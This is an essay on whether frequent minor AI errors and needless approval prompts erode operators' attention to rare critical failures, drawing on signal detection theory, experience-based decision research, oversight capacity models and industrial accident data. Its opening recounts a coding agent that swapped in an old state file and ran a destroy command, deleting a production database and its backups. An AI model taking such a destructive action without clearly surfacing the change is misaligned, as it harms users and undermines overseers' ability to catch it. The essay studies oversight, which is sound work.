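# How frequent minor AI errors affect operators' attention to rare critical failures

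## The question and the terms it needs

In human oversight of an AI system, a person called the operator watches what the system does and can correct or stop it. Most of the faults an operator deals with are minor errors, whose consequences are small or easy to reverse, but a very few are critical failures, whose consequences are grave or irreversible. Many systems also send the operator needless prompts, which are requests for attention or approval about something that turns out to be harmless. Psychologists and engineers have long studied how such experience changes attention in people who watch instruments, fly aircraft or work among hospital alarms. AI systems that act on a user's behalf have made this a concern for many more people. It is still an open question whether frequent minor errors and needless prompts make operators worse at catching the rare critical failure or keep them alert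 to it.

A developer who works with an AI coding agent, a program that writes code and runs commands on the developer's machine, may approve its actions all day. Nearly all are harmless, some contain small faults, and one would destroy data. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes an evening roughly like this. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to remove the duplicates.

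While the agent did that, Grigorev fetched the state file from the old machine. The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current one with it, but Grigorev did not notice. It then printed a message that it would finish the clean-up with Terraform's destroy command. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run. But the old state file listed the live system behind his course platform, and the command deleted all of it, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from a copy that he could not see in his own account.

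Grigorev caught the minor error and, within about an hour, missed the critical one. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to the small setup mistake on the new laptop, which had also produced the duplicates, so the minor error was a real warning. We can't tell from one evening whether catching it made him more or less careful. He may have relaxed because he had just fixed a problem easily. He was also busy with a second computer at nearly eleven at night, and the swap of state files that made the command dangerous had happened out of his view. Any of these could have led him to approve the command, and much of the difficulty in studying this subject is distinguishing between them.

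### Three kinds of exposure

Discussions of "alert fatigue" often group together events that could affect attention in different ways. For example, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications, lists both too many true alarms and many false ones as causes of the same condition. For an operator of an AI system, it helps to separate real minor errors, needless prompts and long runs without errors.

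An operator who finds a real minor error, such as a misnamed variable, learns that the agent makes mistakes and gets a little practice at finding them, but also sees that this mistake did no harm. These lessons can either raise or lower the operator's attention, which is why the effect of minor errors is the hardest of the three to predict.

An agent that issues a needless prompt has done nothing wrong, but the operator can learn that its prompts rarely matter. Two processes may follow. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond more slowly or less often to true alarms after many false ones because they have come to distrust the alarm. Habituation, the second process, requires no belief. Schmid, Wilson and Rankin (2015), in *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function*, describe it as a progressive decrease in the response to a repeated stimulus that is not caused by tired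 muscles or adapted sense organs. It is such a basic form of learning that researchers look for it in plants, and *Learning in Plants* lists its usual features. Habituation comes faster when the stimulus is weak or repeats rapidly, it spreads to similar stimuli, and a strong new stimulus brings the response back.

The spread to similar stimuli matters most here, because a dangerous permission prompt usually looks like all the others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains if approved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that research on permission prompts outside software development has found that people attend less to repeated warnings over time.

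During a long error-free run, the operator comes to expect fewer errors. Their response to errors doesn't wear out, because there are no errors to respond to. Observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and their performance also declines the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). This decline first appeared in the Mackworth Clock Task, in which participants watched a moving clock hand for rare irregularities. In a more recent task, it begins within three minutes.

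In real work these factors occur together, and they are not independent. An agent that makes more minor errors also gives its operator shorter error-free runs. An experimenter who compares "many errors" with "few errors" therefore changes both the error rate and the length of those runs, and needs to say which is supposed to affect the operator's attention.

### Two opposite predictions

On one view, frequent minor errors make operators more tolerant of faults. After seeing many faults cause no harm, an operator concludes, reasonably at first, that faults from this system do not matter much. The operator then checks more quickly and is more willing to assume that a strange-looking command is correct. Whole organisations can become tolerant in the same way, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance.

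The opposite prediction is that minor errors keep operators checking. Each error reminds them that the system can fail, which keeps their trust close to what its reliability justifies (researchers call this match trust calibration). A system that almost never errs would then be more dangerous to supervise, because it encourages automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier experiments that are consistent with this prediction. Complacency was more likely with highly reliable automation, and people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

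That evidence supports the alertness prediction but does not settle it. If the frequent failures are of the same kind as the missed ones, more failures give operators more practice at spotting the target. People worry about the case where the frequent and critical failures differ in kind. For example, correcting forty clumsy variable names gives a developer no practice in recognising a command that deletes the wrong database.

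The disagreement is about what an operator generalises from a harmless error. An operator who concludes that the system makes mistakes will think a serious failure is more likely, and should check more. If the operator instead concludes that the system's mistakes do little harm, they will expect a failure to do less damage and will check less. It seems quite possible that one operator draws both conclusions from the same error, becoming better at spotting faults but less willing to act on them.

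### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, keeps those two changes apart. It treats each judgement as a decision about whether a signal is present. In the present case the signal is a destructive command. Stopping one is a hit and approving one is a miss. Stopping a harmless command is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct rejection. ("False alarm" has a second use, for a warning that a machine gives when nothing is wrong. There the mistake is the machine's, while in signal detection it is the operator's.)

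The theory assumes that every command gives the observer some amount of evidence of danger, on average more for destructive commands than for harmless ones, with overlap between the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, or how well the observer can tell the two sorts of command apart. The response criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence that the observer demands before calling something a fault. If H is the share of destructive commands that the operator stops, F is the share of harmless commands that the operator stops, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

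d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose a company plants 20 destructive commands among 1,000 that an operator reviews, and repeats the exercise a few months later. The counts below are invented, and the last two rows are alternative outcomes of the second exercise.

| Outcome | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exercise | 16 | 4 | 49 | 931 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
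| Second, operator demands more evidence | 10 | 10 | 6 | 974 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Second, operator discriminates less well | 10 | 10 | 207 | 773 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In both versions of the second exercise, the operator catches half of the destructive commands instead of four-fifths, and only the false alarms differ. An operator who has become reluctant to object stops hardly any harmless commands, whereas one who can no longer tell them from destructive ones stops a great many. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticise vigilance research mainly on this point, since much of it has reported only detection rates and read every decline as a loss of sensitivity. They add that when observers give almost no false alarms to begin with, the number cannot fall further, so a stricter criterion looks the same as lower sensitivity.

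Researchers have recently applied the framework to AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it for people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems in general as a signal detection task. The latter also notes that detection can fail because of a poor interface or too little time, regardless of the operator's attitude. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two hypothetical forensic analysts whose AI tools lead them to weigh evidence differently. The analysts can perform equally well overall but have different patterns of error, and for rare, critical failures the pattern matters more than the total.

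### Three tests for desensitisation

Desensitisation here means a fall in an operator's response to serious failures that is caused by repeated exposure to harmless events and is larger than the evidence justifies. People often use the word more loosely. Michels and colleagues found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, and their own working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. Of the 27 measures they counted, 16 were questionnaires, but a nurse can feel worn out by alarms and still answer every one that matters. Habituation doesn't prove harm either, since a developer may stop being startled by a prompt and still read it. The stricter definition gives three tests for desensitisation.

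To show that detection of critical failures falls, a study has to count them separately from minor errors. If an operator sees 99 minor errors for each critical one and stops reporting the minor ones, the overall detection rate falls sharply even if the operator still catches every critical failure. A researcher needs about 40 critical failures in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. Few workplaces have that many, so experimenters insert them deliberately.

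**Checking falls further than the evidence justifies.** An operator who checks a better system less often may be doing the right thing. Merritt and colleagues report that some researchers object to inferring complacency from a missed error, because doing so is circular and defines the state by its supposed result. The alternative is to compare actual checking with some optimal rate. In the simplest version, a check is worth making when p × h × L is greater than k, where p is the probability that the action is destructive, h is the chance that a check catches it, L is the time lost if it goes ahead, and k is the time a check takes. If a deletion loses 24 hours of work, and a check takes half a minute and catches four in five destructive actions, then checking is worthwhile whenever more than about one action in 2,300 is destructive. A few hundred harmless actions are too few to show that the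 true rate is lower than that.

Such a benchmark can change how we interpret an experiment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scored how participants in a flight simulation divided their attention. Those with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they became more efficient over time. If experience with the automation were making them complacent, we would expect their monitoring to become less efficient.

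To show that exposure to harmless events reduces checking, a study must rule out other causes, such as tiredness, workload and improvement in the system. Workload is a particularly serious alternative. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Time spent working is another possible cause. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people blocked a planted dangerous command less often later in a session, but by then they had both seen more prompts and worked for longer. A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to many or few harmless events and hold the hours, other duties and rate of serious failures constant. Even this would not fully separate exposure from workload,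 because every extra prompt adds a little work.

A high approval rate passes none of these tests, though people often cite it as proof that operators have stopped paying attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Anthropic infers that many users are clicking by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The inference may well be correct, but the approval rate cannot establish it. In the invented exercise above, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of the commands. The operator who had become reluctant to object approved 98.4 per cent and missed half of the destructive commands. A reviewer who refused 20 commands at random would also approve 98 per cent, but would catch fewer than one destructive command on average.

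The approval rate also doesn't show how harmful a mistake would be or how often dangerous requests occur, so it can't be used to judge how much checking was warranted. The contrast with plans is suggestive, though people may reject a plan simply because they want something else built. A single rate can't establish causes because it doesn't compare more exposed operators with less exposed ones, and even a rising rate is ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The way people supervise can also change. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often while it works, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*.

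## Models of how experience changes checking

To judge whether an operator's checking has fallen too far, we need to know how much checking the situation called for and how experience should have changed that amount. Signal detection theory gives the best response criterion for an operator who knows how common and how harmful faults are. Bayesian updating describes how a perfect reasoner would learn how common they are. Real operators fall short of both standards, and two other models describe how they might do so. In one, operators rely on a handful of recent experiences, and in the other, they run out of attention. These models make different predictions about the effects of frequent minor errors, so evidence can in principle distinguish them.

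### The best response criterion

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, set out the standard rule for placing the criterion so as to do best over many decisions. For an operator who reviews commands, it is

β = [P(harmless) / P(fault)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

c = ln β / d′.

P(harmless) and P(fault) are the shares of commands that are harmless and faulty. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off the operator is after stopping a harmless command than after letting it run. The cost of a miss is how much worse off they are after approving a faulty command than after stopping it. The operator should stop a command when the evidence is at least β times as likely for a faulty command as for a harmless one. The criterion c is the logarithm of β divided by the sensitivity d′. It is zero when the operator favours neither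 response and positive when they lean towards approving.

Suppose that one command in 100 is faulty, that stopping a harmless command wastes two minutes, and that missing a fault loses an hour. The odds against a fault are 99 to 1, so β = 99 × 2/60 = 3.3. An operator with a d′ of 2.5 should set c at 0.48, which means stopping 78 per cent of faulty commands and 4 per cent of harmless ones. If the fault instead occurs once in 10,000 commands but missing it loses 101 hours, or 6,060 minutes, then β = 9,999 × 2/6,060, which is again 3.3, so the operator should require as much evidence as before even though faults are a hundred times rarer.

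If the rarer fault still lost only an hour, β would be 333 and the best criterion would be 2.3. Even an ideal operator would then stop only 14 per cent of faults. People who miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect) may therefore be responding sensibly to that rarity. Missing more of them becomes a mistake when the rare faults also do much more harm.

People seem to be worse at adjusting for payoffs than for rarity. They commonly place the criterion between neutral and the best position, which Locke and Robinson call conservatism. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that in human experiments the criterion moves too little when rewards are unequal and comes closer to the best position when frequencies are unequal. *Decision making from economic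 and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) also notes that people do not easily adapt to payoffs.

This could matter a great deal for critical failures, because their rarity raises the optimal threshold for intervening while their cost lowers it. In the example above, an operator who took full account of rarity but gave the cost term in ln β only half its proper weight would stop 54 per cent of the common faults and 20 per cent of the rare, costly ones. The right figure is 78 per cent for both. The 20 per cent is not an estimate, since the half weight is invented and some of the experiments behind these findings used ratios of only three to one. The example does show that an operator could neglect critical failures without any desensitisation, by giving too little weight to their cost.

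An operator may also face both kinds of fault in one stream of commands. Critical faults would then be only one in a hundred faults but account for half of the expected loss. An operator who knew only about the common kind would stop 78 per cent of faults, while one who knew about both would stop 85 per cent. The gap is fairly small because the criterion depends on the logarithm of the loss.

### When a minor error is evidence of a critical one

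The rule above assumes that operators know how often faults occur. They have to estimate this, and critical failures are usually too rare for operators to estimate their frequency by counting them. Minor errors can help with the estimate if they share causes with critical failures, as they did when Grigorev lost his database.

Suppose a coding agent has a one in ten chance of being confused about which system it is working on. Confusion raises its rate of minor errors from 2 to 20 per cent of commands, and its rate of critical errors from one in 10,000 commands to one in 500. The operator can't observe the confusion but can estimate its probability with Bayes' rule. Each minor error multiplies the odds that the agent is confused by ten (20/2), and each command without a minor error multiplies them by 80/98.

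| What the operator has seen | Chance that the agent is confused | Expected critical failures per 10,000 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 2.9 |
| One minor error | 53% | 11 |
| Two minor errors in a row | 92% | 18 |
| Ten commands without an error | 1.4% | 1.3 |

One harmless mistake should nearly quadruple this operator's estimate of the risk from the next command. A run without mistakes should lower the estimate, but not below the sound agent's rate of one in 10,000.

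The effect of minor errors on the expected rate of critical failures depends entirely on the ratio of a confused agent's minor error rate to a sound agent's. If both choose clumsy variable names equally often, the ratio is one, and the expected rate of critical failures stays at 2.9 after one clumsy name or forty. The two kinds of error then have separate causes, and the minor errors are no reason to check more for critical failures.

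Minor errors are no reason to check less either. A large number of commands without a critical failure does justify some relaxation. An operator might start out believing that one command in 1,000 causes a critical failure, with as much confidence as if they had already watched 1,000 commands and seen one such failure. After 500 more without one, the estimate should fall to one in 1,500. If minor errors and critical failures have separate causes, the estimate should be the same whether those 500 commands contained fifty minor errors or none.

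When any error could be harmless or disastrous, it can be rational for an operator to check either less or more after a minor one, depending on what the operator knew beforehand. An operator who was already sure how often the agent makes errors should check a little less, while one who was already sure how serious its errors tend to be should check more. Engineers have used failure statistics to study whether minor and serious faults share causes.

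### Learning from a few experiences

Bayes' rule describes an operator who remembers everything and weighs it correctly. Psychologists who study decisions from experience, in which people learn the odds from outcomes they experience, have found that people depart from this. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students six choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others pressed two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then chose one button to play for money.

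In the choice most like checking, students could take a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, much as a routine check can be worth the small effort. Of the students who had read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had learned from samples. People acted as if a rare event were more likely than it really was when they had read about it, and less likely when they relied on experience.

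Small samples partly explain this because they tend to miss rare events. The students drew a median of 15 outcomes per choice, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the choice just described, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones, with the second half of a student's draws predicting 75 per cent of choices and the first half 59 per cent. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person has seen.

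By the same arithmetic, experience is a worse guide to the rate of critical failures because they are rarer. If one output in 1,000 contains a critical failure, a person who checks 500 outputs has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, chance of encountering none. Another 30 per cent of people will encounter exactly one, a rate of one in 500, which is twice the true figure. The remaining 9 per cent will encounter two or more. If 100 operators each check 500 outputs, the average rate they encounter will be about right, but some 61 of them will have no first-hand reason to think that the system ever fails badly. Each operator would need to check about 3,000 outputs for 95 per cent of them to encounter at least one critical failure.

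Telling operators the true rate may not fully correct this. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, found that people underweight a rare event even when they have experienced it at its true frequency. The experiments in *Click Or Skip*, by Roth, Wänke and Erev (2022), suggest the same about checking. On each of 100 trials, 48 participants chose between accepting a product straight away and checking it first. Accepting it unchecked earned 2 points nine times in ten and lost 11 otherwise. Checking earned 1 point, or lost 1 when it uncovered a problem. Checking was therefore better on average (0.8 points against 0.7) but worse on 90 per cent of trials.

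On the first trial, 71 per cent of participants checked. By the third, 23 per cent did, and the average over all trials was 41 per cent. After every trial the computer showed participants what both options would have paid, so a typical participant saw about ten of the large losses, whether or not they had checked. Not knowing about the rare event therefore can't explain much of the shortfall in checking.

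Roth and colleagues explain too little checking with what they call the naive sampler model. In the model, a person making a decision recalls between one and nine past trials at random and picks the option that did best on average in that sample. Most such samples contain no large loss, so checking usually looks like a waste. The model also correctly predicted too much checking when checking usually gained 1 point but occasionally lost 10, which made it a bad policy on average. Participants in that condition checked 64 per cent of the time.

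In this model, how often a check pays off matters much more than how much it saves. In another experiment, with different payoffs, cutting the cost of a check to a fifth raised checking only from 18 to 27 per cent. A small bonus worth the same on average as this cut, but which made checking the best choice on three trials in four, raised it to 60 per cent.

Similar behaviour appears outside the laboratory. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, recount a finding that Yechiam, Erev and Barron published in 2006. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new vehicles in Israel paid extra for a car radio with a front panel they could remove to deter thieves. After two weeks, most of them had stopped removing it. Their purchase suggests that they had once thought the precaution worthwhile, and few can have had a radio stolen in that time. However, some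 may have stopped because removing the panel was more of a nuisance than they expected, which isn't a mistake about rare events.

Plonsky and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which players chose a reckless option 91 per cent of the time, even though they had read that it carried a 2 per cent chance of losing 60 points. That figure overstates how readily people neglect a rare loss, because one reckless player exposed everyone else to the same loss, which made being careful alone worse than joining in. Plonsky and colleagues caution that people who sample first and choose only once, as in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, are sometimes more sensitive to rare extreme outcomes. Supervising an agent is a repeated choice, so the lower sensitivity found in repeated choices is probably more relevant.

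Minor errors can make checking worthwhile for an operator. Suppose an agent makes one critical error per 1,000 outputs and no minor ones. If the operator recalls one to nine past outputs, as in the naive sampler, only about 0.5 per cent of those samples will include a critical error, so the operator will almost never check. If the agent also makes a minor error in every tenth output, and finding one is worth more than the effort of nine checks, about 39 per cent of samples will include an error worth finding, and the operator will check about 39 per cent of outputs. Many of those checks could also catch a critical failure if the same inspection would reveal both kinds of error.

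If the minor errors are too trivial to be worth a check, checking falls back to 0.5 per cent. To the operator, finding such an error is much like answering a needless prompt. This makes the tolerance view more precise, since frequent errors sustain checking if finding them is worth the effort, and otherwise reduce it. The experiments did not test this extension to AI oversight. Their participants always learned what a check would have shown, but an operator who approves a command unread may never learn of a small error in it. An operator who has stopped checking might therefore not notice that the agent has become worse.

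### Reviewers with limited attention

An operator can hold accurate beliefs and still be too tired to act on them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets less reliable with every case after a certain number. A program called a guard scores each action that an agent proposes from 0 to 100 for risk. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the others, meaning that it sends them to a person. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

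r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of cases that the guard has sent so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases, 60 per cent at the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can then get through either because the guard escalates too few actions and lets some dangerous ones run without review, or because it escalates so many that the reviewer is worn out by the time the dangerous ones arrive. Turan varied the guard's threshold over 125 actions and found that a middle setting let the fewest dangerous ones through.

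| Reviewer's capacity (cases) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simpler example shows when sending fewer cases is safer. Suppose that one destructive command sits at a random place among 200, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the guard sends all 200, the reviewer has a 38 per cent chance of catching the command. If the guard sends only the 25 that it scores as riskiest, the reviewer will catch the command whenever it is among them. Sending 25 is therefore safer if the guard includes the command more than 38 per cent of the time. A guard that chose at random would include it only 12.5 per cent of the time, so sending everything would be safer. Limited attention therefore makes more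 review harmful only if the guard is reasonably good at recognising which cases the reviewer can skip.

Turan measured some parts of this model and assumed others. The guard's risk scores were measured, with fixed rules scoring the clear cases and a language model scoring the ambiguous ones. Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. To estimate how much reviewers might disagree about these labels, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, rather than recruiting human reviewers. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

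Turan assumes that reviewers tire and says explicitly that the middle optimum follows from this assumption. Turan also chose the perfect start, the capacities, the 2-point drop per case and the 20 per cent floor without fitting any of them to data from people, and the formula includes no recovery after a rest. The 125 actions are deliberately difficult, and 83 of them count as dangerous, so a best share of 64 or 72 per cent can't carry over to ordinary work, in which nearly every action is harmless. Turan gives a precise account of how more oversight could make a system less safe, but that account still needs support from a human study.

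Even if such a study confirmed the curve, it would not establish desensitisation. In this model, reliability depends on how many cases the reviewer has handled, not what they contained, so a hundred needless prompts reduce it as much as a hundred dangerous commands. The harm comes from workload, which a study must rule out to meet the definition of desensitisation.

### What each model predicts

The table applies the models to the three kinds of exposure, on the assumption that needless prompts carry no information about the agent's state and that operators believe nothing else about the system has changed.

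| Model | Frequent minor errors | Frequent needless prompts | Long run without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, shared causes | More checking | No change | Less checking, down to a floor |
| Bayesian, separate causes | No change | No change | Slightly less checking, as safe outputs accumulate |
| Small samples of experience | More checking if the errors are worth finding, less if they are not | Less checking | Less checking |
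| Limited attention | Fewer catches only if the errors add cases to review | Fewer catches | No effect of its own |

Several models predict that checking falls during a long run without errors, so that result does little to distinguish them. The timing of checking after a critical failure would help more. An operator who relies on small samples should check more at first, then return to the earlier level within a few dozen outputs as the failure becomes one memory among many. A Bayesian operator should stay more careful for as long as the cause might still be present. Responses to the harm done by a miss would also help. A tenfold rise in that harm shifts the optimal criterion for flagging an output as much as a tenfold rise in the frequency of faults, but people who learn from small samples should respond much more to frequency.

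Hits and false alarms are less useful for testing limited attention. Turan's formula gives the reviewer's misses but not their false alarms, so it fits both a tired reviewer who approves everything and one who guesses.

An experimenter could test several of these predictions at once by planting critical failures and counting how many each operator catches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in agents' output to detect failing oversight. One group could review 300 outputs, 30 of which contain minor errors worth fixing, while a second reviews 300 without minor errors and a third reviews only 100 without minor errors. All three groups would then review outputs containing the same planted critical failures. The limited-attention model predicts that the two groups with 300 outputs will catch equally few of these failures and that the group with 100 will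 catch more. The small-sample model predicts that the group that saw minor errors will catch the most.

The experimenter could also tell every operator, truthfully, that the minor errors come from a component that can't cause a critical failure. A Bayesian operator would then ignore them, but one who learns from small samples would still check more. If the group that encountered minor errors caught fewer of the planted failures than the other group with 300 outputs, the most likely cause would be the minor errors themselves.

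## Whether minor faults predict serious failures

A minor error should make an operator more alert to critical failures only if the two share causes, and whether they do depends on the system. Safety engineers have debated the same question about industrial accidents since 1931.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many readers concluded that the ratio is fixed, so that preventing small accidents prevents large ones in proportion. They also concluded that small and large accidents have the same causes, and that luck decides how bad the result is. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis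 using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) gives a modern form of the idea of shared causes, in which similar networks of factors may lie behind both near misses and actual harm.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his data are lost. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, asked the co-author of a later edition about the data, but the co-author had worked only from the earlier editions. Those editions differ on what Heinrich counted. The first says that all 330 accidents had the same cause, the second calls them similar, and the third adds that they involved the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes. His fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, mentions a study of over 5,000 cases, while Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, put the number at about 50,000. Manuele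 points out that 5,000 cases in Heinrich's proportions would include more than 4,500 accidents in which nobody was hurt, and firms rarely kept files on those.

Heinrich also used "major injury" for any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and most of these were not deaths or even fractures. So even a correct ratio would provide little information about fatal accidents. In Manuele's example, a builder backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratio, he would have a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

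### Later tests

If the ratio of minor to serious injuries were fixed, the two would fall together. In the United States, the rate of recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid, fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016. Yet 5,190 people died at work in 2016, the most in eight years, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*. The comparison is imperfect because the number of deaths also depends on how many people are working. Insurance figures cited by Manuele are better evidence that serious injuries fell much more slowly than minor ones. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much.

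Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, go further. They found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths at ten construction firms over 15 years, and infer that deaths happen for different reasons. That inference seems too strong. They also found that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the injury rate was random, and such a noisy measure would hardly track deaths even if the underlying risks rose and fell together. (They give their total as 3.26 trillion working hours, which must be a mistake, since it would require more than 100 million full-time workers.)

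*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) covers far more workplaces and follows each one over time. It uses records from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012, with 668 fatal events, to estimate how much each additional incident in one year multiplied a mine's probability of a fatal event the next year.

| Additional incident | Without controlling for hours worked | Controlling for hours worked |
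|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Minor injuries predict deaths in the middle column largely because big mines have more of both. With hours worked accounted for, the two milder kinds of injury barely predict deaths. Moore and colleagues warn that this adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, so they treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds.

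Near misses may still predict deaths when the two milder kinds of injury don't because the near misses in these records are serious. Mines have to report only certain dangerous events, and 73 per cent of the near misses were roof falls, which can easily kill. The milder injuries mostly had other causes. Handling materials caused 34 per cent of the injuries that led to lost working days, but it isn't among the ten leading causes of death. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29 per cent of deaths but only 10 per cent of those injuries.

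Smaller studies that looked directly at causes have reached conflicting results. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, examined trains passing signals at danger on Dutch railways and found the same patterns of failure in accidents and near misses. By contrast, *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024) compared 38 construction incidents and found that two causes differed sharply between serious and minor cases. Safety experts, who judged each case without knowing how it had ended, found that direct controls, meaning physical safeguards that work even when someone makes a mistake, were missing in all 13 serious cases and one of the 13 minor ones. A work plan was missing or ignored in 12 of the serious cases and three of the minor ones.

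Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose their cases. Minor injuries had to involve little physical energy, and low-energy hazards often need no special safeguard. The study also included 12 near misses that could have killed someone. These resembled the serious cases in lacking controls, but the researchers had defined them as cases without such controls. With 13 cases in a group, only very large differences could reach significance. For instance, experts saw poor hazard recognition in 92 per cent of serious cases and 54 per cent of minor ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

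The same paper reports a finding by Linda Bellamy that helps reconcile the two sides. She compared fatal and non-fatal accidents involving the same type of hazard and found that they shared causes, but in different proportions. Ventilation had failed in 36 per cent of fatal explosions and 13 per cent of non-fatal ones. This suggests that small accidents are informative about large ones when they involve the same hazard, but that a general count of small accidents is not. A coding agent that writes to the wrong folder has shown a weakness that could also make it delete the wrong folder. Its clumsy variable names, like the miners' cut fingers, are less informative about serious failures.

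### Texas City

In 2004, BP's Texas City refinery had the lowest recordable injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for American refineries. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP's injury rate was reassuring about slips, falls and cuts, but it gave little information about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for a sign that process safety was sound.

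Minor events that shared a cause with the Texas City explosion preceded it, although some accounts say that small failures gave no warning. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most previous start-ups. BP did not investigate these events, which had ended harmlessly, much as NASA's shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals before the Challenger disaster. BP's managers were watching a different set of minor events.

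An operator's count of an agent's minor errors could be misleading about the risk of serious failures. If most of the minor errors are formatting mistakes, the count will fall when the formatting improves, whether or not the agent gets better at handling credentials or backups.

### What a clean record can show

The obvious alternative is to ignore minor errors and count critical failures directly. The trouble is that a count of zero is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. Suppose that each output independently has the same probability p of containing a critical failure. The chance that n outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

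(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

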